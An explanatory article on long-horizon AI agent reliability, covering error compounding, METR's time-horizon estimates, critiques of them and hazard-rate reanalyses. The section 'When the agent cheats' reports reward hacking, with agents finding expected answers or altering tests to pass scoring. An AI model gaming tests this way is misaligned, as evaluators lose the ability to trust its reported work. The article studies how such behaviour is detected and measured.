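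The difference matters for repair because restoring the right value should fix an error that the model has only carried forward. When Serval put the true count before every later message, the model returned to that count within two steps in all 20 runs. A single reminder was less reliable when irrelevant text kept arriving. Of 15 runs in which the count had gone wrong, eight recovered for at least five steps, but four of those eight later went wrong again.

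### Agents with tools

These artificial tasks leave out much of what agents do. The ledger and the running sum involve no planning, offer no choice between valid routes and give the model no test results that might reveal a mistake. An agent with a command line could also do the running sum with a short program. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026), which studies models without tools for similar reasons, notes that a model with tools can still fail to call one when it needs to, or misuse the result.

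Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had models compute MD5, a standard function that turns a text into a 32-character code. Tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to carry four large numbers correctly from call to call over 196 tool calls. On one hosting service, gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, produced a code in 34 runs, and the code was correct in 21 of them (62%). The simple formula, which multiplies the per-call accuracy across all calls, predicts 14% at 99% accuracy per call.

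However, another 71 sessions on the same service produced no code, and nearly half of these stopped within the first 24 calls. If we count all 71 as failures, the success rate is 20%, but the true figure is unclear because some were development runs that the researchers had aborted. Still, many failures came near the start, whereas we would expect them to come later if risk simply grew with length. Other failures happened at a fixed point in the calculation. Seven long runs skipped the same eight rounds, 40 to 47 out of 64, and none of the successful runs did.

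Pai and Xian also found that success collapsed when the software removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context. Moving the same reasoning into the model's visible messages did not restore success, so lost information cannot fully explain the collapse. In the running-sum experiment, however, removing old turns helped. Whether a long history helps or harms therefore depends on the model and on what the task requires it to remember.

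The evidence from more realistic tasks is mostly observational. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reviews several such results. For an early coding agent based on GPT-4, attempts to edit a file eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Some files are harder to edit than others, so this doesn't show that the first failure caused later ones. A study of repeated runs on Toolathlon, a test of tool use, dealt with this problem by controlling for the model and the task. It found that after a call that departed from the standard sequence, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it too. This is better evidence that one deviation leads to another, but not every deviation is a mistake, and an agent that has taken one unusual step may need to take another.

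Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in existing descriptions of failed agent runs by searching for agents that repeated earlier mistakes until the run failed. They estimated that something like self-conditioning appeared in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (a text simulation of household tasks). But an agent may also repeat a mistake because it keeps meeting the same obstacle. And without successful runs, we cannot tell how often agents repeat mistakes and recover.

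Errors that carry forward are common in realistic work too. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of data analysis over many turns, attributed 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and 69% of Kimi-K2.6's to problems specific to long tasks. The largest group was wrong intermediate results that spoiled later ones. As with Serval's altered count, such errors can ruin a run without raising the rate of new mistakes.

In Wang and colleagues' study, a language model read 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and identified the earliest fault that led to each failure. The median fault came 18% of the way through the run. The first of several faults tends to come early even at a constant error rate, so this result doesn't show that agents are most likely to go wrong early. By my calculation, an average of just under four such faults per run, occurring at a constant rate, would give the same median.

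### Can an evaluator see failure coming?

If early faults decide the outcome of many runs, it would be useful to detect them before the agent spends hours on a run that will fail. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent's uncertainty gives early warning of failure. Five open-weight models answered difficult research questions using web search, with up to 80 tool calls per run. At each step the agent stated its confidence from 0 to 100, and the researchers also calculated several uncertainty measures from the model's token probabilities.

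Each signal's score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Halfway through a run, no signal scored above 0.60 on average, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. At the last step, the agent's stated confidence scored 0.85. Combining the signals did not improve early prediction.

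Li and colleagues think this is largely because agents change direction. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, 87% of runs contained at least one explicit change of approach, and the average was 8.5 per run. An agent may have little confidence in a search it later abandons for a better one. In the five steps before the last change, confidence was almost uncorrelated with success, but the correlation grew steadily afterwards. The researchers found the same pattern among questions of similar difficulty.

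This is a problem for any metric that averages confidence over all steps, since most of those steps may belong to abandoned searches. It also shows a kind of repair that the running-sum experiment rules out. But it doesn't show that early mistakes are harmless, because an agent can be confidently wrong. In Wang and colleagues' sample, 72% of the failed runs contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. A grader who knew the right answer might detect errors much earlier than a metric based on the agent's confidence would.

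### Do repeated attempts fail in the same way?

Two agents with the same success rate can fail differently. One may give the same wrong answer every time, while another gives a different one on each attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by running models at least 30 times on most questions. They divided the error into bias, which is the error of the model's average behaviour, and variance, which is how much single attempts differ from that average. Their measure is the share of the error that comes from variance:

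$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}}.$$

For coding tasks, they recorded which of a task's tests the agent's program passed. If an agent passes a test in a share $q$ of its attempts, its error on that test is $1-q$, its squared bias is $(1-q)^2$ and its variance is $q(1-q)$. Dividing the variance by the error gives an incoherence of $q$, which is 0 for a test that the agent always fails and 0.9 for one that it fails in one attempt out of ten. A very good agent can therefore have high incoherence if its rare failures do not repeat, so comparisons are most informative between groups with similar success rates.

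The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models. Incoherence was higher on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so the researchers also split the attempts at each question at the median length and compared the two halves. The longer attempts succeeded about as often as the shorter ones, but they were again more incoherent, meaning that their failures were less repeatable.

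That comparison removes differences between questions, but it does not show that length causes the inconsistency, since an attempt may become long because the agent has already gone wrong. The measure also uses only final results, so it does not show when attempts began to diverge. It still matters for making agents more reliable. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several attempts reduced incoherence, but, as with voting in the Towers of Hanoi, this does little to correct a mistake the agent makes every time.

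## How do evaluators measure the length of task an agent can complete?

METR, whose data Ord used for his half-life calculation, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human instead of by the number of steps. For each agent, it estimates a 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which the agent should succeed half the time. The agent passes or fails each task as a whole, so the calculation doesn't use step scores.

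Forecasters and journalists often cite these estimates. Critics dispute whether the time a task takes humans measures its difficulty well enough to justify the conclusions people draw, and some of METR's own data support the critics.

### Timing people and fitting a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks. These were 97 software tasks that take people between one minute and 30 hours, seven machine-learning projects of eight hours each, and 66 single actions that take at most 30 seconds. In one of the shortest tasks, the agent has to identify which of four files is a shell script. In a task of about an hour, it has to write a program that converts data from one format to another, inferring the rules from examples alone. In an eight-hour task, it has to make a tool that tests trading strategies run 30 times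 as fast.

METR timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, in more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the durations of its successful attempts. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, so a very slow attempt has less effect than it would on an ordinary average. For 21 tasks with no human attempts, METR estimated the time itself.

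They then ran each agent about eight times on each task. A program scored every attempt, and where the score was a number, the researchers converted it to a pass or a fail using a threshold based on human performance. Finally, they fitted a logistic curve to each agent's results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $t$ is the task's human time, $h$ is the agent's 50% horizon and $\beta$ controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure chooses the $h$ and $\beta$ that best match the agent's passes and failures, with less weight on each task from a large family of similar ones. If the logarithms are natural, the same curve can be written with $b = \beta$ as

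$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b},$$

which statisticians call a log-logistic curve. At $t = h$ it gives 50% whatever the value of $b$.

Suppose an agent has $h = 60$ minutes and $b = 1$.

| Human time of task | $t/h$ | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.25 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 0.5 | 67% |
| 1 hour | 1 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 2 | 33% |
| 4 hours | 4 | 20% |
| 8 hours | 8 | 11% |

To find the horizon at any success level $q$, we solve $S(T_q) = q$, which gives

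$$T_q = h\left(\frac{1-q}{q}\right)^{1/b}.$$

For $q = 0.8$ and $b = 1$, the fraction is 0.25, so the 80% horizon is 15 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to $b$ between about 0.77 and 1. The half-life model has no separate steepness parameter, so it always puts this agent's 80% horizon at 19 minutes. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which fits METR's curve to mathematical programming puzzles, notes that letting the steepness vary requires one extra parameter for each model.

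### Human time is not running time

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where METR publishes its estimates, explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for two hours. An agent that finishes a task in 20 steps gets the same credit as one that needs 300, provided both stay within the limits on time and tokens, so the horizon doesn't measure how many steps an agent can take before it makes a mistake.

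The measurement also depends on what counts as one task. METR does not count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each do one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. This rule excludes work that is long only because it is repetitive, but evaluators still have to judge whether a task splits into independent parts.

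The 50% is an average across tasks of similar length, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may have a much higher or lower chance of completing a particular two-hour task. METR looked at tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours for an agent using GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at two hours and 17 minutes. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, a model's attempts at a task either all passed or all failed, compared with the 60% or so expected if human time fixed each model's chance of success and repeated attempts were independent. Tasks that take humans the same time must therefore differ a good deal in how hard they are for a given model.

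### The estimates from 2025 to 2026

In the original paper, horizons ranged from two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (2025). The horizon had doubled about every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues trusted this trend more than any single horizon. If the suite's tasks at some length are unusually easy, every model's measured horizon will be too long, but the growth from one model to the next will change much less.

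The tasks in the suite soon became too short. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original estimates took human contractors eight hours or less. In January, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which used a larger suite of 228 tasks to re-estimate the horizons of 14 of the 33 models measured so far. The new horizons were mostly within the old confidence intervals, but the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Over the full series since 2019, which combines old and new estimates, the doubling time was 196 days.

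Even the larger suite had few very long tasks. To locate the 50% point, METR needs both tasks the agent usually fails and tasks it usually completes. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of five to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the model had solved some of the hardest tasks, which left little evidence for an upper limit on its horizon. He concludes that the apparent acceleration of the preceding months may have been a statistical artefact.

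*How to game the METR plot* makes a related criticism of an earlier version, which had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the models the paper discusses. One or two extra successes would therefore have lengthened a model's horizon noticeably. Most of these tasks involved cybersecurity or machine learning, areas in which AI companies specifically train their models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

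METR published its next major update on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results for public models on work related to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage in MIT Technology Review, the update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The same report put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, and METR's interval for Opus 4.6 shows how uncertain even a 12-hour estimate can be.

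The models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. In one, they designed new AI evaluations, which METR researchers scored. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, though press accounts differ. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, is easier to use when a program can check the answer. We therefore expect progress on METR's older tasks, which all have automatic checks, to overstate progress on tasks that need judgement.

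### When the agent cheats

An agent can sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, for example by finding the expected answer or altering the test. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR looks for it with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the scores. Whether a run passes therefore depends partly on what the agent did along the way, even though METR counts only the outcome.

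These decisions can change the result more than twentyfold. In June 2026, METR's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. Counting a cheating run as a failure lowers the horizon, and may understate the agent's ability, because the agent might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success raises the horizon by giving the agent credit for work it didn't do, so neither choice is obviously right.

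Such choices change the horizon more when the curve is flatter, meaning $b$ is smaller. If a scoring rule multiplies the odds of success by $k$ at every task length, it multiplies the horizon by $k^{1/b}$. Doubling the odds doubles the horizon when $b = 1$ but quadruples it when $b = 0.5$. The longest tasks in METR's suite took people about 30 hours, so the estimates of 71 and 270 hours extrapolate well beyond the data.

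### Does human time predict difficulty for an agent?

*The “Length” of “Horizons”* says METR seems to hope that the time people take to complete a task could serve as a common unit for measuring roughly any kind of model on any kind of task. For this to work, tasks that take people longer must also be harder for AI systems, and by a consistent amount.

Nguyen and Fithian tested this on the 228 tasks of Time Horizon 1.1. They used item-response theory, a set of methods from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In a simplified form, their model of an AI system with ability $\alpha$ is

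$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta f(\log_2 t),$$

where $p$ is the chance of success and $f$ converts human time into difficulty. METR's curve assumes that $f$ is a straight line, so each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian let $f$ bend wherever the data required it.

The fitted curve was close to straight over most of its range but almost flat between two and 30 minutes. Half-hour tasks in METR's suite were barely harder for AI systems than two-minute ones. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

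A model's 50% horizon can grow a lot with little change in ability if its success rate is almost the same on short and long tasks. For example, a model that completes 52% of two-minute tasks and 48% of half-hour tasks has a 50% horizon somewhere in between. If a small improvement raises both rates by three percentage points, the horizon moves past half an hour, even though the model can do almost nothing new. METR's estimates rose from about four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, so much of that tenfold growth took place in the range where a horizon in minutes is least informative.

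Nguyen and Fithian tried 12 scores, and on all of them the flexible curve predicted success on tasks outside the fitted data better than the straight line did. Much of the improvement came from models with horizons between two and 15 minutes, and some of those horizons moved outside METR's original confidence intervals. The flat region matters less for more recent models.

The finding does not undermine the overall trend. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the estimated abilities $\alpha$ and plotted them on the same chart, the result was almost identical to METR's. METR's chart may therefore track a steady rise in ability quite well, even where its labels in minutes are misleading. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the straight line to continue for longer tasks. The curve could flatten again beyond 30 hours, and a modest gain in ability could then make a model appear to jump from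 days to weeks.

They also set out wider conditions for a valid horizon, including that the tasks represent real work and that human time means the same thing across tasks. They assume METR's tasks meet these conditions and test only whether human time predicts difficulty, and whether it does so equally well at all lengths. Human time predicts difficulty well overall on METR's software tasks, but they cite other studies that found a much weaker relationship for understanding videos and for a broad range of economically useful tasks. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across different kinds of valuable work.

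### Whose hour?

An hour's work for a newcomer may take an expert a few minutes. METR tested this with a small set of changes to its own software. Contractors took five to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers to fix a problem. At those ratios, a task that METR would label as one hour could take a maintainer three to 12 minutes. Agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or a freelance contractor two hours.

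In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR based its results on a very small and biased sample of people. His criticism of the sample's size is fair, since METR usually had about four attempts at each task. By Nguyen and Fithian's count, METR also lacked valid human times for 29% of tasks and used an expert's figure instead.

Another problem is that METR's original study timed the longer tasks using only successful human attempts, which made up 286 of the 558. If slower people are more likely to give up or fail, the recorded times are too short for a typical tester, and so are the horizons based on them. The testers' unfamiliarity with the work has the opposite effect, lengthening horizons relative to those based on an expert's time.

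*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) estimated how much these problems affect the results. Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The source is an independent blog post, not a reviewed paper, and AI wrote practically all of its code, but readers can check its data and method.

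The trend should survive errors that greatly change the horizons, because overstating every human time by a factor $c$ overstates every horizon by the same factor. On a logarithmic scale, this adds $\log c$ to each point and leaves the slope unchanged. The doubling time changes only if the error differs between short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler identifies one such possible error: METR may have assigned stronger testers to harder tasks, which the public data cannot rule out. That would make long tasks look shorter than they are for an average tester and lead METR to underestimate the rate of progress.

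### Tidy tasks and reliable work

Witkin's other main objection is that the tasks are unrealistic, and he cites METR's own list of how they differ from real work. The agents never have to cooperate or compete with other agents, they rarely have to use a scarce resource efficiently, and few tasks have severe penalties for mistakes. Every task also needs a result that a program can score, which leaves less room for value judgements.

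Kwa and colleagues tried to measure this problem by scoring the longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the environment changes while the agent works and whether the task is novel. Among tasks of similar length, models did worse on the messier ones. However, performance improved at a similar rate on more and less messy tasks, and showed no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. This supports METR's trend only within the range of messiness it tested, since even its messiest tasks were scored automatically. METR has also found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

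Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of claims about AI progress, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% success is a low bar and that a chart based on it shows nothing about dependable performance. METR's 80% horizons partly address this objection. They are much shorter than the 50% horizons, but in the original study they doubled at nearly the same rate, every 204 days.

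METR has no direct evidence of the 99% horizon, the task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time. Measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and the result would be very sensitive to faulty tasks. If 2% of the tasks in a suite were impossible, even a perfect agent would pass only 98% and would have no 99% horizon. The fitted curve still gives a value, but that value depends heavily on the curve's steepness, $b$. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the 99% horizon is about ten minutes if $b = 1$ and two and a half minutes if $b = 0.77$. Marcus is right that nobody should infer reliable performance from the published chart.

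METR has made many of these points itself. In January 2026, Thomas Kwa, one of the two lead researchers on the original paper, responded to misinterpretations of the work in the METR note *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*. METR also explains on its web page that an eight-hour horizon would not allow AI to automate all jobs, because most jobs involve other people, prior knowledge and goals that no program can score. There is therefore little disagreement over what METR measured, but Witkin goes further, arguing that the measurements are almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers.

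OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) offers a partial test using data from inside the company. It gives success rates for agents working on OpenAI's own research tasks, grouped by how much human work the tasks would need. The horizons in this table come from fitting METR's curve to the two rates for each month, treating every task in one group as taking about 2.8 hours and every task in the other as taking about 5.7 hours.

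| Month in 2026 | Success, 2–4 hours | Success, 4–8 hours | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, while the 80% horizon barely moved. Agents improved most on the longer tasks, so the curve of success against task length flattened. The 80% figures are sensitive to small changes in the results because they lie far below the range of the data. If success on the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October had been 30% instead of 35%, the implied 80% horizon would have been 36 minutes.

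The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such data discredit forecasts based on METR's chart. He puts the 80% horizon for real tasks at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He finds that METR's 80% horizon for current models, estimated from a general index of AI capabilities, is 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

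Part of this gap probably arises because OpenAI's researchers know their own systems, so an hour of their work may correspond to many hours for one of METR's contractors. But even the largest ratio METR found, 18 to one, would leave about a twofold gap. Messier tasks or errors in Naam's extrapolation may explain the rest. The kind of work also matters. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Real requests can also be ambiguous or impossible, and Naam adjusts OpenAI's figure to allow for this. The adjustment matters a good deal at the 80% success level, since an agent that completed every feasible request would still fall short of that level if more than a fifth of short requests were impossible.

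## Does the fall in success on longer tasks show how agents fail within a task?

METR's curve gives an agent's success rate on tasks of different lengths. Several researchers have also used it to infer how agents fail within a task, treating the drop in success between one-hour and two-hour tasks as the risk of failing in the second hour. On this reading, agents become less likely to fail as they go on. That is hard to reconcile with Hou and colleagues' results on repetitive tasks, where accuracy fell faster with length than it would at a constant error rate.

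METR's one-hour and two-hour tasks are different tasks, and its data do not include an agent's success rate on the first hour of a two-hour task. The shape of the curve of success against task length may reflect how agents fail within a task or how much tasks of the same length differ from each other.

### From a constant hazard to a declining one

Ord proposed in 2025 that each agent has a half-life, which assumes a constant hazard, or chance of failure per unit of time. He took the model's good fit to the data as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them could end the attempt, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. He offered the constant hazard as a starting assumption and suggested that departures from it might show what agents were doing wrong or right.

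In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) looked for such departures in the blog post *Peto's paradox and the future of AI agents*. The title refers to the observation that whales get far less cancer than their size and lifespan would suggest, probably because their bodies are better at correcting errors. Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last:

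$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}}.$$

Here $s$ sets the time scale and $\kappa$ controls how the hazard changes over time. If $\kappa = 1$, the hazard is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. The hazard rises if $\kappa$ is above 1, as it does for a car part that wears out, and falls if $\kappa$ is below 1. With $\kappa = 0.6$, for example, the hazard at 100 minutes is 40% of the hazard at ten minutes.

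Hamilton found $\kappa$ below 1 for every model and for METR's human testers. It was about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. More powerful models had a lower hazard overall, but their $\kappa$ was no closer to the human value. Hamilton interpreted this to mean that agents overcome problems as they work, though less well than people do, and that developers might need to train for this ability directly.

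The value of $\kappa$ makes a large difference away from the 50% horizon. The table applies the formula to three cases with the same 50% horizon.

| Length of task | Constant hazard | $\kappa = 0.6$ | $\kappa = 0.37$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the 50% horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to the 50% horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten times the 50% horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

A lower $\kappa$ means more success on very long tasks and less on short ones. For an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour, changing $\kappa$ from 1 to 0.6 cuts the 99% horizon from 52 seconds to 3 seconds.

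In February, Ord wrote that Hamilton had convinced him that agents probably don't have a constant hazard. He was persuaded because $\kappa$ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. But he was puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5, which had a long 50% horizon and an unremarkable 80% one. A human-like $\kappa$ would have explained this, but the model's estimated $\kappa$ was similar to that of other models.

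Neither Ord nor Hamilton thought the data could settle the exact shape of the curve. METR's log-logistic curve fit better for seven models, and the Weibull curve fit better for another seven. The two curves are almost the same in the middle, but Ord notes that the Weibull puts the 99% horizon at one twentieth of the log-logistic figure. Hamilton estimated that comparing the curves at failure rates near one in 10,000 would take at least 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

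He also warned that task length and difficulty are almost the same thing in METR's data. This is a bigger problem than the choice of curve.

### How a mixture of tasks produces a falling hazard

Suppose that, at every task length, half of an agent's tasks are hard, with a half-life of 10 human minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of 100. The hazard within each task is constant, at about 0.069 per minute for the hard tasks and 0.0069 for the easy ones. An evaluator who doesn't know which tasks are which sees only the overall success rate.

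| Length of task | Success, hard tasks | Success, easy tasks | Overall success | Overall hazard per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.038 |
| 10 minutes | 50% | 93% | 72% | 0.029 |
| 30 minutes | 12.5% | 81% | 47% | 0.015 |
| 100 minutes | 0.1% | 50% | 25% | 0.007 |

The overall hazard is the rate at which the overall success curve falls, as a share of the success that remains. Near zero minutes, it is the average of the two hazards. By 100 minutes, the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks, so almost every success is on an easy task and the curve falls at the easy tasks' rate. The overall hazard has dropped by four fifths, even though the hazard did not fall during any run.

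A Weibull curve through the overall success rates at 10 and 100 minutes has a $\kappa$ of about 0.62, close to the 0.6 that Ord gives as typical for agents. The same $\kappa$ can therefore come from an agent whose risk of failure falls steadily during a run, or from one with a constant risk on a mixed set of tasks.

Demographers have known about this effect for decades. The frailest members of a population tend to die first, so the death rate among the survivors can fall even while each person's risk is rising. Ord suggested in 2025 that this might explain METR's human results, and added in a footnote that it could also affect the figures for agents if tasks differ in their hazard per minute.

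The tenfold difference in the example is not extreme. In the LessWrong post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss measured how much tasks that take humans the same time vary in difficulty for AI systems. He used item-response theory, as Nguyen and Fithian later did. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard for the models as an average task 4.7 times as long. Two tasks of the same length, one a standard deviation harder than average and the other a standard deviation easier, therefore differ in difficulty as much as two average tasks whose lengths differ about 22-fold.

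Part of this spread probably comes from errors in the human times. A statistician who works with METR replied that Moss had included tasks whose times METR had only estimated. He recalled hearing that, for tasks with both an estimated and a measured time, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time. Labelling tasks with the wrong length also flattens the curve.

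Moss also concluded, less convincingly, that METR's 80% horizons apply to tasks of average difficulty for their length, and that the horizon on a randomly chosen task is far shorter. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, he got 0.8 minutes instead of METR's 15. METR's side replied that its curve is fitted to all the tasks at each length, including hard ones, so it already comes closer to describing a random task. Moss accepted that he had been wrong to say METR's method describes the average task, but maintained that it doesn't quite describe a random one either. The statistician's own model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's.

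### What the curve can and cannot rule out

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, worked out exactly how much the curve leaves open. Ruiqi Zhao, of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, gives each task its own level of difficulty $Z$, so that the chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

$$p = e^{-Z\,(t/s)^{k}}.$$

The parameter $k$ describes how the hazard changes within a single task, while $\kappa$ comes from fitting one curve to all tasks together. Differences in $Z$ can make the overall hazard fall faster than the hazard within each task, but never more slowly, so the fitted $\kappa$ is only a lower limit on $k$. A $\kappa$ of 0.6 is compatible with a $k$ of 0.6 (a falling hazard), 1 (a constant hazard) or 2 (a rising hazard). When Zhao simulated tasks with a constant hazard and varied their difficulty, the fitted $\kappa$ was 0.53.

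The same limit applies to METR's own curve, with its steepness $b$ in place of $\kappa$. If $b$ is below 1, meaning the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, all three kinds of hazard remain possible. More tasks and more precise timings would not distinguish them, because all three give exactly the same curve.

A steep curve is more informative, because in Zhao's model, if $b$ is above 1, $k$ must be too, which means the hazard rises. A single success curve can therefore provide evidence of a rising hazard, though it can't establish a falling one. Zhao's estimates of $b$ from METR's first data release were slightly above 1 for two of the leading models, o3 and GPT-5.

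METR's curve could flatten if its tasks differed enough, even if agents became more error-prone as each task went on. This removes the apparent conflict with Hou and colleagues, who varied the length of one kind of task at a time. In *Three hazards under one horizon* (2026), a preprint described by Zhao, Pranay Mahendrakar likewise argues that accounts based on a constant hazard, on worsening steps and on a log-logistic curve describe different levels of the same data. He says that which account is right barely affects the trend in 50% horizons but affects every forecast of high reliability. He recommends that evaluators run each task repeatedly and publish how success rates vary from task to task.

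### What a second run adds

In the example, the agent succeeds on 25% of 100-minute tasks. If all the tasks were equally hard, two separate runs of the same task would both succeed 25% × 25% of the time, or 6.3%. The actual rate, known as pass^2, is 12.5%, because both runs succeed a quarter of the time on the easy tasks and almost never on the hard ones. The gap between 6.3% and 12.5% shows that the tasks differ in difficulty, which can't be inferred from the 25% success rate alone.

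It also contains information about the hazard. A single run succeeds on 12.5% of 200-minute tasks, the same as pass^2 at 100 minutes. When the hazard is constant, these two rates are equal whatever the mixture of tasks, because getting through 100 minutes twice carries the same risk as getting through 200 minutes once.

Zhao generalises this to any $k$. If two runs are independent, the chance that both succeed on a given task is

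$$p^2 = e^{-2Z\,(t/s)^{k}} = e^{-Z\,(2^{1/k}\,t/s)^{k}},$$

which is the chance of succeeding once on a task $2^{1/k}$ times as long. The same multiplier applies to every task, so it survives averaging over all of them:

$$\text{pass}^2(t) = S(2^{1/k}\,t).$$

On a chart where each step along the horizontal axis doubles the task length, the pass^2 curve is the single-run curve shifted left by $1/k$ steps. A constant hazard shifts it by one step. If the hazard falls within a task, the length must more than double to double the total risk, so the shift is larger than one step. The shift is smaller if the hazard rises, because less than twice the length is enough. For $k = 2$, the total risk doubles when the task is about 1.4 times as long.

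The more often repeated runs agree, the smaller the shift. If they always agreed, pass^2 would equal the single-run success rate and there would be no shift. Each task would then have a length at which the agent went from certain success to certain failure, which is the steepest possible rise in hazard. The size of the shift matters because runs can agree more often than chance even when the hazard doesn't rise. In the example, where the hazard within each task is constant, two runs of a 100-minute task give the same result 75% of the time, against 62.5% if all tasks were alike.

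The unexpectedly high agreement between runs that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's data is the kind of information this method uses.

### The reanalysis of METR's data

Zhao estimated the shift for each model in METR's two public data releases, using 33 models in the first and 20 in the second. No model's 95% interval lay entirely on the side of a falling hazard in any of the analyses he counts as evidence. This doesn't prove that there is no decline, since many of the intervals also include a constant hazard.

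For the leading models, the estimates instead suggested a rising hazard. The table shows how many models with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes have an interval entirely within the range for a rising hazard.

| Data used | First release | Second release |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks with repeated runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs of runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks that METR timed people on | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
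| Only tasks with estimated human times | – | 0 of 6 |

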